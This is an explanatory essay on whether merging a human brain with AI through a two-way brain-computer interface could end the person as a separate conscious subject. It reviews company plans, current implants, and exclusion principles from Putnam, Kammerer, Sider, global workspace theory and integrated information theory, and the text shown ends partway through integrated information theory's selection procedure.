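# Could merging a human brain with AI end the human as a separate conscious subject?

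## The worry about merging with AI, and the ideas needed to assess it

A brain–computer interface is a device that reads signals from a brain, sends signals into it, or does both. A few technology companies hope that later versions will let people merge with artificial intelligence (AI), with the brain and the AI exchanging so many signals so quickly that they work as a single thinking system. But according to some theories of consciousness, two conscious systems cannot share parts. So if the brain and the AI together became conscious, the brain might stop being conscious in its own right, even while the person's body went on talking and acting as before.

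Suppose a surgeon gives a woman, Ruth, an implant that records from her neurons, stimulates them, and connects her brain to an AI device. Little passes between the two at first, but over the following years engineers add channels and cut delays until the activity of each depends heavily on what the other did a moment before. The brain, the interface and the AI device together form the *composite*. Throughout, Ruth behaves normally, recognises her friends, and says she feels like herself when people ask. Did Ruth, the human who had the surgery, at some point stop having experiences, with something larger having them in her place?

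The case assumes that Ruth behaves normally, which removes the evidence people usually rely on. The parts of her brain that produce speech lie inside the composite, so the words "I feel fine" would come out of her mouth whether the experiences belonged to her brain alone or to the whole composite. Her testimony therefore cannot show whether she is still there. A real link of this strength would probably change a person's behaviour in some way, but the case sets such changes aside to isolate the question about consciousness.

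### Who proposes merging

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, in 2016, and his account of its purpose has changed little since. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) quoted him saying the ultimate goal was to "achieve a long-term symbiosis with artificial intelligence", with medical uses as a stepping stone. His reason, given in remarks at the California Academy of Sciences that Verdict reported, is that even a benign AI would leave humans behind, but a fast enough interface would give people "the option of merging with AI". In September 2026, according to 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026), a Chinese business-news item, he said that human communication peaks at about 100 bits a second while computers exchange trillions, so an AI talking to a person would be like a person talking to a tree.

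Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects something looser and slower. In his 2017 essay "The Merge", quoted in The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*, he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" and said it might take the form of electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He added that the merge would be gradual, and that "gradual processes are hard to notice". He was writing about humanity in general, but the remark also applies to Ruth. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he repeated that "the merge happens slowly" and predicted that at least some people would choose to "plug in". The most extreme form of merging is uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a hostile account of Altman's views, recalls that he once called this the "full-on-crazy version"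 and said he would love it. Uploading raises different problems from Ruth's case because it does away with the brain, while Ruth keeps hers.

Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence", and Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports its funding. Its founders told the journalist behind Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* that they first want to add proteins to neurons so that ultrasound can detect the cells' activity. Ultrasound reaches centimetres into the brain, while electrodes reach millimetres, and it might also alter brain activity. Core Memory adds that most of the necessary technology does not yet exist in a form that anyone could build into a medical device.

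The futurist Ray Kurzweil joined a third company, Subsense, as an adviser in September 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, quotes his aim of merging the smartphone with the brain. Subsense hopes to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, then use magnetic coils in a cap to read from neurons and stimulate them. So far it has made a non-working mock-up of the cap and done some experiments on mice.

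For Ruth's case, the important difference among these plans is whether the device writes to the brain. Altman has doubts about that. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*, he told reporters at a dinner that he "would definitely not sew something to my brain", but that he would like to think a question and have ChatGPT respond. "Maybe I want read-only," he said. A read-only device would work like a private keyboard, sending input from the brain to the AI and nothing back. Ruth's link runs both ways, which is closer to what Core Memory describes as the quest of many people in the field, a device that can read from and write to many parts of the brain.

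### What implants do in late 2026

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024, eight years after an accident left him paralysed from the neck down. Vance describes in *The Merge* how a surgeon removed a disc of skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking of where he wants it to go, which lets him play chess and video games. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by late November 2026, when the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is open to some people with ALS, a disease that attacks the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, as Dent (2026) also reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval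 for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*. The implant is still experimental, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

Decoding speech has gone further than cursor control. Researchers at the University of California, Davis gave an implant to Casey Harrell, who has ALS, and he used it daily for two years without researchers in the room. He produced 2 million words at 56 words a minute, and the implant was 99% accurate in controlled tests (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*).

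People with brain implants have begun to use them with AI assistants. Neuralink has shown a prototype in which a participant in its speech trial called up Grok, the assistant from Musk's own AI company, by thought alone and gave it a task. The participant also phoned his wife in a synthesised voice, according to Губайловский in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли*. An earlier Neuralink patient, Bradford Smith, has used Grok to help compose what he says. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loves horses, Smith chose Grok's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, and he admitted that the idea was not his. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reasonably treats the episode as a puzzle about authorship, but it raises no puzzle about consciousness, because Smith read the options himself and chose the one that amused him.

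None of this is close to a merger. These implants only record brain activity, so Grok's answers reach the participant through his eyes and ears, as they reach anyone else. The electrodes sit in one small region, and Aleph, which is promoting a rival method, estimates in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that a thousand of them capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Writing to the brain is less developed. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists a trial to restore vision as upcoming, but even that would supply a missing sense, which is far from joining a brain to an AI system. R&D World similarly points out that today's best systems decode intended movement or speech, and that writing lasting skills into a brain is a different problem. Neuralink hopes to put an implant in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant*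 (2025), but a healthy person with a cursor implant would be no more merged with AI than Arbaugh is.

The worry is about the companies' stated goals. A person with ALS who is considering the new trial has reason to worry about brain surgery, but the argument below gives her almost no further reason to worry. If a version of it were strong enough to show that she is at risk, it would also show that nearly everyone who types questions into a phone is at risk.

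### Subjects, overlap, exclusion and coupling

A *conscious subject* is anything that has a unified set of experiences at a time. For example, when Ruth sees a cup while hearing a kettle, she has both experiences together, from one point of view. The definition does not require memories, a name or a body of one's own. A composite of a brain and a device could therefore qualify, but the two can also work together without the pair having any experiences of its own.

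Two conscious systems *overlap* when they share some but not all of their parts, or when one lies wholly inside the other. Ruth's brain lies wholly inside the composite, so if both were conscious they would overlap. If her whole brain were conscious, it would also overlap with a conscious system that included the device and her cerebral cortex but not her brainstem, because the two would share only some of their parts.

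An *exclusion principle* is any principle that forbids two overlapping systems from both being conscious subjects. The idea has some everyday appeal. If one cell were removed from Ruth's brain, the rest would surely still support consciousness. That remainder is already in her head before the cell is removed, yet hardly anyone would count it as a second conscious subject. An exclusion principle rules out the second subject, but we need a further rule to determine which of the overlapping systems is the real one.

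*Coupling* is the strength of causal influence, in both directions, between brain and device. Musk's bits per second measure the rate of data transfer, which can be high even when coupling is weak. An implant could send data out of Ruth's brain very quickly with nothing coming back, and she and the computer would still be barely coupled. Coupling comes in degrees, and a little of it needs no surgery. A person using a phone changes what the phone does, and the phone changes what happens in her brain. Whether a given amount of coupling is enough to produce a single conscious system depends on which theory of consciousness one accepts.

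### What "ending" could mean

"Would Ruth survive?" runs together a question about consciousness now, a question about identity over time and a question about value.

The main question here, the one about consciousness, is whether the human being is still a conscious subject at this moment, while the link is running. It concerns a single time, so stating it doesn't require any facts about Ruth's past.

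The question about identity is whether whoever is now conscious is the same person as the Ruth who had the operation. This is separate from whether there is a conscious subject at all. Under a general anaesthetic there may be no conscious subject for an hour, yet the same woman wakes up afterwards, so the absence of a subject does not by itself mean that a person has ended for good. Even if someone is conscious in the same body later, it might conceivably be somebody new.

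The question about value is whether it would be as bad as death if Ruth were lost. Someone could believe that she had ended and still think this much less bad than dying, because her friendships and plans carry on in the composite. Another person could think it just as bad, and crueler because nobody would know to mourn her. Theories of consciousness do not settle this disagreement, and neither view affects whether she is still a subject.

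Assessing the worry requires some attention to identity. Suppose that the composite is conscious and that Ruth's brain, taken alone, no longer is. This could be described as *absorption*, in which a larger conscious system has replaced the smaller one inside it and Ruth is gone. It could also be described as *growth*, in which Ruth is still the conscious subject and her physical basis has gained parts, much as it did when her brain was adding connections in childhood. The same physical system is conscious on both descriptions, but they differ on who the subject is. The philosopher Susan Schneider has argued that merging with AI may end one's life. In Ruth's case, it would do so only if absorption is the right description.

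### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the worry about Ruth looks like this:

1. Once coupling is strong enough, the composite meets the condition for consciousness.
2. Overlapping systems cannot both be conscious subjects.
3. Where the brain and the composite both meet the condition, the composite wins.
4. So Ruth's brain alone is no longer a conscious subject.

In premise 1, "meets the condition" must mean only that the composite has whatever a system needs to be conscious, setting aside any rival that overlaps it. If it meant that the composite *is* conscious, the conclusion would follow from premises 1 and 2, and premise 3 would be unnecessary. Ruth's brain met the condition before the operation, and the argument assumes that it still does, so both the brain and the composite qualify. Premise 2 allows at most one of them to be a subject, and under premise 3, that subject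 is the composite.

Premise 1 does not require the AI device to have been conscious before it was linked to a brain. An unconscious machine could become part of the basis of consciousness through that link. If the device was already a subject, the same reasoning counts against it too, since it also lies inside the composite. Anyone who thinks that only living tissue can support consciousness will reject premise 1 for any electronic device. The section "Which devices could join the brain's conscious system" covers what sort of hardware could qualify and how tightly it would have to connect.

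Denying premise 2 means accepting that Ruth and the composite might both be conscious, one inside the other. Ruth would then go on much as before, as part of a larger subject she might never notice. "Whether conscious systems can overlap" weighs the arguments on each side. "Evidence from divided and joined brains" then covers patients whose brain hemispheres were surgically disconnected and twins whose brains are joined, because these cases come closest to testing the premise.

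The argument fails without premise 3, which is easy to overlook. If an exclusion principle were combined with a rule favouring the smaller system, Ruth would remain conscious and the composite of Ruth and her equipment would not be conscious. "Rules that favour the part and rules that favour the whole" compares the options. "How integrated information theory picks out one conscious system" then explains the theory that gives the most exact answer, in which a calculation, not size alone, determines which system is conscious.

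Step 4 concludes that Ruth's brain alone is no longer a subject. To conclude that Ruth herself has ended, we need a further premise, that she was absorbed into something else rather than growing. Which of these happened might depend on the speed and manner of the change. Her link to a complete AI system could gradually strengthen, or her brain could receive a long series of tiny additions, none of them much of a mind by itself. "Slowly strengthening the link to a complete AI system" and "Adding or replacing small parts one at a time" discuss these cases separately, because a slow change that protects Ruth in one may not protect her in the other.

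## Rules that favour the part and rules that favour the whole

An exclusion principle implies that Ruth and the composite can't both be subjects, but it doesn't settle which of them is. In *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, Roelofs argues that under such a principle an ant and its colony are "in competition" for consciousness, and that we need to know more before we can say which one is conscious. A reader of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog asked why, if the United States and its citizens can't all be conscious, we shouldn't conclude that the citizens are unconscious. Schwitzgebel answered that we already know individual people are conscious, so the country must not be. That answer works for citizens but not for Ruth, because introspection is no better than her testimony at showing whether the experiences belong to her brain or to the composite.

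The outcome depends both on whether the rule favours the part or the whole and on where Ruth's own boundary lies. So far we have treated her as the part and the composite as the whole. But an implant might itself be conscious, and if it did enough of her remembering and deciding, we might count it as part of her, as we do a transplanted kidney. Ruth would then be the whole and the implant the part. The same rule can therefore protect her in one case and threaten her in the other.

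### Putnam's clause

One of the best-known rules favouring the part appeared in 1967, inside a theory of pain. Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, proposed that pain is a functional state. An organism is in such a state because of how it responds to inputs, moves between internal states and produces behaviour, whatever it consists of. He pictured an organism as a machine with a table. For each combination of internal state and sensory input, the table gives the probability of every next state and every movement. A "Description" of an organism is a true statement that its states fit some such table. The hypothesis then has four clauses:

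1. Every organism that can feel pain is a machine of this sort. (Putnam admits that everything is.)
2. Every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind, which probably involves something like preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors for damage.
3. No such organism divides into parts that separately have Descriptions of that kind.
4. For each Description of that kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that the organism is in pain when, and only when, it receives some of them.

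Clause 3 is an anti-nesting principle. Putnam defended it in one sentence, saying that it excludes "swarms of bees as single pain feelers". In *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, Barnett (2008) imagines a colossal human figure that comes over the horizon, destroying everything in its path, and turns out to be a swarm of bees. In deciding whether to fire missiles at it, he suggests, we would count the suffering of each bee but no additional suffering for the swarm as a whole.

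Under the clause, an organism with qualifying parts cannot feel pain, but the parts keep any capacity for pain they already had. Ruth's brain had the right sort of Description before the operation and still has it, so the composite that contains it feels nothing and Ruth remains a conscious subject. This rule therefore makes it false that the composite replaces Ruth as the subject.

Whether the clause excludes the composite depends on how many of its parts must qualify, a question Block discussed in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). If all of them must, the clause does not exclude the composite, because the interface has no preferences and feels nothing. Ruth would then be a subject inside a larger subject. If one qualifying part is enough, the clause excludes the composite, but it also implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites cannot feel pain. Block therefore considered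 a middle reading, on which a whole cannot feel pain if some part of it has the right organisation and plays a "crucial role" in giving the whole its organisation. Ruth's brain plays such a role in the composite, so on this reading she survives and the composite feels nothing.

Even the middle reading is too strong as it stands. Ruth's brain minus one neuron has very nearly the same organisation as her whole brain, and accounts for nearly all of that organisation. The clause would therefore rule out pain in the whole brain, then in the brain minus one neuron for the same reason, and so on down to the smallest clump of cells that has the required organisation. To avoid this, a defender of the clause has to exempt parts that are almost the whole. But when a brain is combined with one small chip, the brain is almost the whole of the composite, so the clause no longer excludes that composite.

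### When the implant is the conscious part

Suppose the implant runs an AI that has preferences, learns, and registers damage to itself, and that we count it as part of Ruth. If one qualifying part is enough to disqualify a whole, Ruth stops feeling pain when the surgeon switches the implant on. On Block's middle reading, a conscious implant that sits idle in her skull doesn't threaten her own consciousness, but it starts to when her memory or speech comes to depend on it.

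Even then the clause disqualifies only the whole made up of brain and implant. Her brain without the implant contains no AI, and if it has the right organisation by itself, it can still feel pain. The clause leaves no human subject only if the implant has taken over a function her brain needs in order to feel anything. If a stroke destroyed the tissue that performed this function and the implant replaced it, the brain alone would no longer qualify, the brain with the implant would have a disqualifying part, and the implant would be the only subject left in her head.

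Block devised a case that tests whether a conscious part can do this. People much smaller than our elementary particles live in a distant region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible. They discover our kind of matter and decide to imitate it. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons, staff each one with experts on the particle it stands for, and fly the ships so that they behave just as the particles would. Together the ships form great masses of what seem to be oxygen and carbon. You arrive, suspect nothing, and found a colony. You breathe the "air" and eat plants grown from the "carbon". Bodies constantly exchange molecules with their surroundings, so within a few years you consist mainly of these ships and their crews.

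These people have minds and give your matter its characteristics, so clause 3 implies that you can no longer feel pain. Block thinks this is plainly wrong, because the electrochemical workings of your synapses have not changed and no technique of psychology or neurophysiology would reveal any difference in you. He concludes that what matters is how the minds of the parts contribute to the working of the whole, not merely that they are present.

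If Block is right, the stroke patient's implant does not end her merely by being conscious. But the colonist's case is as favourable to survival as such cases get, because the replacement alters only the colonist's microphysics. An implant that reproduces the signals of lost tissue changes the patient's neurophysiology but not her psychology, so her case is still fairly close to the colonist's. An AI that contributes ideas of its own changes how she thinks, and Block's verdict on the colonist gives little reason to think she would survive that.

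Barnett rejects Block's verdict. Block assumes that you are a composite object, and so infers that the composite of ships must be conscious if you are. Barnett suggests that if you looked at your body through goggles strong enough to show the fleet, the idea that the fleet itself has experiences would seem as absurd as ever. He thinks this is because we naively think of a conscious being as something without parts. The idea that a pair of carrots could feel pain also strikes us as absurd, and conscious parts can't be the reason, since carrots have no minds.

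Barnett concludes that anyone who thinks conscious beings have parts should stop relying on intuitions like the one about the swarm. He does not claim that conscious beings lack parts. His conclusion weakens Putnam's clause more than the colonist example does, because the swarm was the only support Putnam offered, and our reaction to it may have nothing to do with the bees being conscious.

### Kammerer's restricted principle

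Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, tried to keep the idea behind Putnam's clause without its casualties. He was answering Schwitzgebel's argument that a country gathers information, represents itself and pursues goals well enough to meet most materialist conditions for consciousness. Kammerer starts from a whole, W, with a functional property P that is normally sufficient for W to have some conscious state S. His principle adds an exception. W does not have S if at least one part of W plays a role in its functional organisation that meets both of these conditions:

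- **(A)** Given the nature of the role and our theory of consciousness, playing it requires the part to have conscious mental states that represent W: what W is, what it does, or what it should do.
- **(B)** If no part of W played a role of that kind, W would no longer have P, or any other functional property sufficient for S.

Kammerer thinks citizens meet both conditions, because they have conscious thoughts about their country, and without those thoughts the country would lose the complex organisation that made it a candidate for consciousness. Neurons meet neither condition. The same is true of the insects in a thought experiment by Schwitzgebel, who imagines mammoth-like aliens that each have ten million insects in their head and hump instead of neurons. The insects know nothing of the creature they inhabit, so on this view the creature can be conscious even if the insects are too.

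When Ruth is the part, the result depends on how she uses the link. Suppose the composite can design a bridge only because she keeps in mind what the device is good at, decides which problems to give it and checks the results. Her role requires conscious thoughts about the composite, so the composite has no conscious thoughts about the bridge. Suppose instead that signals pass between her cortex and the device without her noticing, and she never thinks of the two as a system. Condition A then fails, and the composite may well be conscious. So the principle gives no reason to deny that the composite is conscious when the link is seamless, as it would need to be in a true merger. Ruth keeps her consciousness in both cases, because the principle rules out conscious states only in wholes.

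Kammerer discusses a case close to that of a conscious implant inside Ruth, in which tiny conscious organisms replace some of a person's neurons. If the organisms do only what neurons do, unconscious cells could do it too, so condition B fails and the person stays conscious. If they instead set out to make the person talk about a theorem too complex for any normal human to understand, she would say the right things without having conscious thoughts about the theorem. She would still have her ordinary experiences and hear herself speaking. Kammerer adds that her thoughts about the theorem are conscious if the organisms rewire her brain once and she can then discuss it unaided, but not if they have to keep intervening.

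A conscious AI that models Ruth and composes her remarks about mathematics would be in the same position as the organisms. Ruth would lack the thoughts behind the remarks, which is disturbing, but she would still be a conscious subject. Oddly, if the AI were not conscious, the principle would give no reason to deny that the thoughts were hers, even if she said the same things.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls this the best defence of an anti-nesting principle he has met, but still rejects it. His main example is Leo, who manages the video feeds from one sector of an ocean trench and so unknowingly helps a conscious group to see that sector. On Tuesday Leo learns about the group, but his work doesn't change. On Wednesday he is depressed and about to stop, but carries on because he would feel bad about blinding the group. On Thursday he feels better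 and no longer needs that motive. His conscious thoughts about the group seem to be required only on Wednesday, so the group would lose its visual experience of the sector for that day, although its processing and behaviour never changed. The composite's experiences could stop and resume in the same way, disappearing on the days when Ruth kept the link running only from a sense of duty to the larger system.

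Kammerer had answered an early sketch of this objection in the comments on Schwitzgebel's blog. If a person can do the job without thinking about the group, he wrote, then the group does not depend on anyone's thinking about it, so condition B fails and the group stays conscious throughout. The published reply argues that such a strict standard leaves the principle applying to almost nothing. Kammerer allows that something can fill a complex role without being conscious. Beings who behaved exactly like American citizens, but had no conscious thoughts about America, could then keep the country running, so no role would strictly require such thoughts. It is hard to see how a standard strict enough to stop the flickering could still rule out a conscious United States.

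Kammerer and Schwitzgebel also disagree about whether there is good reason to accept Kammerer's principle. Kammerer argues from simplicity that we should ascribe consciousness to something only when the mental states of other subjects cannot explain its behaviour, which is why nobody ascribes it to a puppet. Schwitzgebel replies that the same reasoning might count against human consciousness, since cells could in principle explain what people do. Group-level explanations are also often simpler. An army landed at a certain beach because it offered the clearest path to the capital, and an account of every private's motives would be much longer. Roelofs makes the related point that a table causes nothing that its legs and top do not cause, yet few people think it extravagant to believe in tables. In the blog comments, Kammerer conceded that the lack of a deeper justification is a real problem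 for his principle.

### The problem of the many and the maximality rule

Rules that favour the whole come from a different puzzle. A cloud minus any one of its droplets would count as a cloud if it floated by itself, so where we see one cloud there seem to be an enormous number. Peter Unger named this the problem of the many. Merricks (1998), in *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*, used a version of it to argue that the arrangement of a person's atoms does not determine whether those atoms make up something conscious.

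Suppose a woman loses one atom from her left index finger. The remaining atoms make up a conscious being. Just before the loss, those same atoms had the same properties and arrangement. If their properties and arrangement settle whether they make up something conscious, they already made up a conscious being then. That being would not have been the woman, because she had one more atom. The same reasoning applies to every other atom she could lose and remain conscious, so there would have been many conscious beings where she was. Merricks thinks there was obviously exactly one, and concludes that the properties and arrangement of atoms do not settle whether they make up something conscious.

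Sider (2003), in *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, rejects another premise, that being conscious depends only on what a thing is like in itself. He compares being conscious to being a house. If one window of a house had never existed, the rest would be a house. Since the window does exist, the rest is only a large part of a house and does not count as one. Sider calls a property *maximal* if large parts of a thing that has it lack it for this reason. He thinks our concept of consciousness allows only the largest candidate in the vicinity to count as conscious. On this view, the woman minus an atom is not conscious until the atom is actually removed.

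In Ruth's case, this rule seems to favour the composite. But Sider's version excludes only large parts. Her brain is a large part of the composite if the device is a chip, but a much smaller part if the composite includes a complete AI system that fills several rooms, in which case the rule may not apply to her brain. The rule deals with near-duplicates that have the same thoughts. Merricks (2003) notes in *Maximality and Consciousness* that Sider does not mean to rule out a larger conscious being made up of billions of conscious beings, as a body is made up of cells.

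The rule also takes very little away from the thing it excludes. An early draft of Sider's paper used the term "pseudo-consciousness" for meeting all the intrinsic requirements of consciousness, such as having a working brain. In a review of Merricks's work, Sider says that being conscious is roughly having this property while not being part of something slightly larger that also has it. The woman minus an atom has the property, and only a "technicality" stops her from counting as conscious. He thinks we use the word "conscious" this way because it keeps the number of conscious beings manageable.

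Merricks objects that this only relabels the crowd of near-duplicates. They still have all the phenomenology of consciousness, and none of them could tell by introspection whether it was conscious or merely pseudo-conscious. Merricks also thinks such a crowd has absurd moral consequences, since some of its members would not survive a haircut, and so a haircut would be tantamount to murder. Moran, in *Living without microphysical supervenience*, sides with Merricks but grants that his argument threatens to make consciousness mysterious, with differences that nothing explains. The point about relabelling seems a fair objection to Sider, but it is reassuring for Ruth, because if Sider is right, her brain goes on having its experiences inside the composite and loses only the label "conscious".

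The worry about merging therefore depends on a stronger rule, strict maximality, under which the largest system that meets the condition for consciousness has experiences and the systems inside it have none. How we use the words "house" and "cat" cannot justify this rule, because a convention for counting things cannot stop anyone's experiences. Defenders of the rule would have to propose it as a law of nature.

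They would also have to accept that using tools can end a person's consciousness. Pruss (2019), in *Functionalism and maximalism*, adapts a thought experiment in which a clerk who knows no Chinese writes sensible Chinese replies by following rules for handling the characters. In Pruss's version, the clerk needs one stylus and one wax tablet to do this. A functionalist, who thinks the right organisation is enough for consciousness, has to say that the system of clerk, stylus and tablet is conscious. The clerk is a large part of that system, so under maximality he becomes a zombie (a being that behaves normally without any experiences) as soon as he starts work, which Pruss finds absurd.

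He considers applying maximality to particular kinds of experience, instead of to consciousness in general, to avoid this problem. The clerk could then be bored while the larger system enjoyed a Chinese novel. But if the novel had a slow passage and both were bored in exactly the same way for a moment, the clerk's boredom would vanish.

The clerk is the closest case in this literature to Ruth with her device, and his equipment cost almost nothing. It is open to dispute whether his case counts against the strict rule or against functionalism's generous condition for consciousness, but the two together would end human subjects far too easily. There is also no obvious reason to stop at the composite. As Schwitzgebel observes, most proposed conditions for consciousness are probably met by some parts of a person and also by some larger systems she belongs to, such as a company or a nation. Under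 the strict rule, if a nation were conscious, none of its citizens would be, including Ruth, whether or not she had surgery. Integrated information theory favours the most integrated system rather than the largest, as the section "How integrated information theory picks out one conscious system" explains.

When the implant is a conscious part of Ruth, the strict rule favours her. Ruth is the larger system, made up of her brain and the implant, so she has the experiences and the implant has none. This may be physically the same arrangement as the one in which the composite had the experiences and her brain had none. The difference is whether we count the implant as part of her, and so whether she has grown or been absorbed. The section "Adding or replacing small parts one at a time" discusses that question.

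### Adding a maximality rule to global workspace theory

Global workspace theory, one of the leading scientific accounts of consciousness, starts from specialised processes, or modules, that work largely in isolation. One module, for example, turns sound into recognisable speech (Schwitzgebel, *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*). *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the workspace as a circuit that selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all the modules, so that a person can talk about it, reason with it or act on it. On this theory, to be conscious of something is simply for it to have entered this circuit.

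In the human brain, the circuit consists of neurons with long fibres, which are found throughout the brain but are denser in the prefrontal and parietal cortex and in the temporal areas that handle later stages of processing. Information enters the circuit abruptly. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, activity either "ignites", amplifying itself and spreading widely, or dies away without the person noticing anything. The circuit can hold little at once, so one content tends to keep others out.

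The theory does not obviously restrict workspaces to living tissue. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) argues that it would be odd to set different conditions for biological and artificial systems, since the theory explains consciousness by how a system organises information. The theory also has no exclusion principle. Mørch (2025), in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*, points out that a workspace minus one neuron would also be a workspace, as would the same workspace minus a different neuron, so the theory as it stands seems to imply very many overlapping conscious systems. Shanahan, in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, provisionally accepts the theory's central claims but argues that they do not fully explain the conscious subject. This matters for Ruth because we can know which information is conscious without knowing how many subjects are conscious of it.

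Suppose she sees a small bird with a red tail and wonders what it is. The image ignites in her workspace, and the broadcast reaches the modules that handle speech, memory and movement. Her device also picks up the broadcast and searches for a match. A read-only device would put the answer on a screen. Ruth's writes the answer, "redstart", into her cortex as a pattern of stimulation, which has to compete with other signals, such as the smell of coffee, for entry to the workspace. If the pattern is too weak, it fades like a subliminal image. If it ignites, the word spreads to her speech and memory modules and back to the device, which looks up where redstarts spend the winter.

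The device now works as one more module. Ruth's brain alone still has many modules and a circuit that broadcasts to them, so it meets the theory's condition, as does the brain with the device. Without an exclusion principle, both are conscious, and Ruth is still a subject. One could object that the conscious system is just the broadcasting circuit, without the modules. In that case the device is no more part of the system than an eye is. It would become part of it if engineers let it carry some of the broadcast, for example by holding a pattern from the visual cortex and relaying it to prefrontal areas. Both the larger circuit that includes the device and the smaller one without it would then broadcast.

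If we add the strict maximality rule, her brain stops being a subject once the larger circuit qualifies. That could happen when the engineers switch on a single relay, even if her own neurons could still run a workspace without it. The evidence for global workspace theory doesn't require this rule. The experiments compare stimuli people notice with stimuli they miss, and don't show whether a slightly larger workspace would deprive a smaller one of experience.

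Ruth's brain could also stop being a candidate for a separate conscious subject without any exclusion principle. If disease destroyed her long-range connections and the device took over their work, her brain alone would no longer contain a workspace, and the composite would be the only candidate.

An implant might have a workspace of its own. Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found something like a workspace in Claude, a language model. It holds the small share of the model's representations that the model can report. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in this workspace, Claude identified a Spanish passage as French but kept writing in Spanish, much as people can do routine things without attending to them. Dehaene and Naccache, commenting on the work, consider it a landmark but urge caution about comparing Claude with the human mind, because Claude has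 no body, no lasting memory of episodes and little of the self-sustaining activity found in brains.

If Ruth's implant did have a conscious workspace, her head would contain two, which might or might not form a third. A reasonable test is whether they compete for one limited capacity. If concentrating on a chess move in her brain kept unrelated contents out of the implant, that would be some evidence of a single combined workspace. If each filled up regardless of the other, they would be more like two people on the telephone, and there would be no larger subject to which an exclusion principle could apply. If the workspaces were combined and the strict rule held, neither her brain nor the implant would be a subject on its own, but Ruth would still be one if she is the whole system.

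The table assumes that the composite meets the condition for consciousness, leaving aside any exclusion rule. In the last column, Ruth is her brain and the implant together.

| Principle | Which system wins | Ruth's brain is part of the composite | A conscious implant is part of Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion principle alone | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Putnam's clause, on Block's "crucial role" reading | The part | She survives and the composite feels nothing | The whole feels nothing; a human subject remains only if her brain qualifies without the implant |
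| Kammerer's principle | The part, but only for states of the whole that depend on the part's conscious thoughts about it | She survives; the composite may be conscious too if the link is seamless | She survives, but lacks any conscious state that depends on the implant's thoughts about her |
| Sider's maximality rule | The whole, over parts that are nearly as large | With a small device, her brain keeps its experiences but no longer counts as "conscious"; with a large one, the rule may not apply | She counts as conscious; a small implant can be conscious too |
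| Strict maximality rule | The largest system that qualifies | Her brain stops being a subject | She is a subject and the implant is not, unless a still larger system qualifies |
| Global workspace theory, no exclusion principle | Every system that qualifies | She survives, perhaps inside a larger subject | She and the implant can both be subjects |
| Global workspace theory with the strict maximality rule | The largest workspace | Her brain stops being a subject once a larger workspace includes it | With one combined workspace, she is the only subject; with two separate ones, her brain and the implant are both subjects |

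## How integrated information theory picks out one conscious system

Integrated information theory (IIT) has its own exclusion principle, which selects the system that loses most when cut at its weakest point, whereas strict maximality selects the largest system. In Ruth's case, IIT could select her cortex, the composite, or a set containing the device and only some of her cortex.

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed the theory in 2004. It identifies consciousness with a system's causal power over itself, meaning roughly how far its present state depends on its own past and shapes its own future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* illustrates the idea with a digital camera. Each sensor responds to light, but the sensors don't affect one another, so a viewer gets information from the picture, but the picture makes no difference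 to the camera as a whole. Neurons in the cortex, by contrast, constantly affect one another.

### The selection procedure

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version, and Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, keep the same procedure in a more recent overview. It starts from a table that gives, for every state a group of units could be in, the probability of every possible state at the next step. The units might be neurons or transistors. To fill in the table, an experimenter would have to put the units into each state and see what followed, because merely watching them would not separate causes from coincidences. The procedure then goes like this:

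1. Choose a candidate set of units. It could be Ruth's cortex, her cortex plus the device, or three neurons and a transistor.
2. Treat everything outside the set as background. To work out the effects of the set's present state, hold the outside units in the state they are actually in. To work out its causes, average over the states the outside units might have been in a moment earlier, giving more weight to the likelier ones.
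3. Find the effect on itself that the set's present state most strongly specifies, and the cause within itself that it most strongly points back to.
4. Cut the set into parts by replacing the signals between them with random noise, in one direction or in both, and work out how much of that causal power disappears.
5. Try every possible cut to find the set's weakest point. The loss there is its system integrated information, φ.
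6. Repeat all this for every other set of units. The set with the highest φ is a complex, and so a conscious system. Discard every set that overlaps it, then search the remaining units for the next complex.

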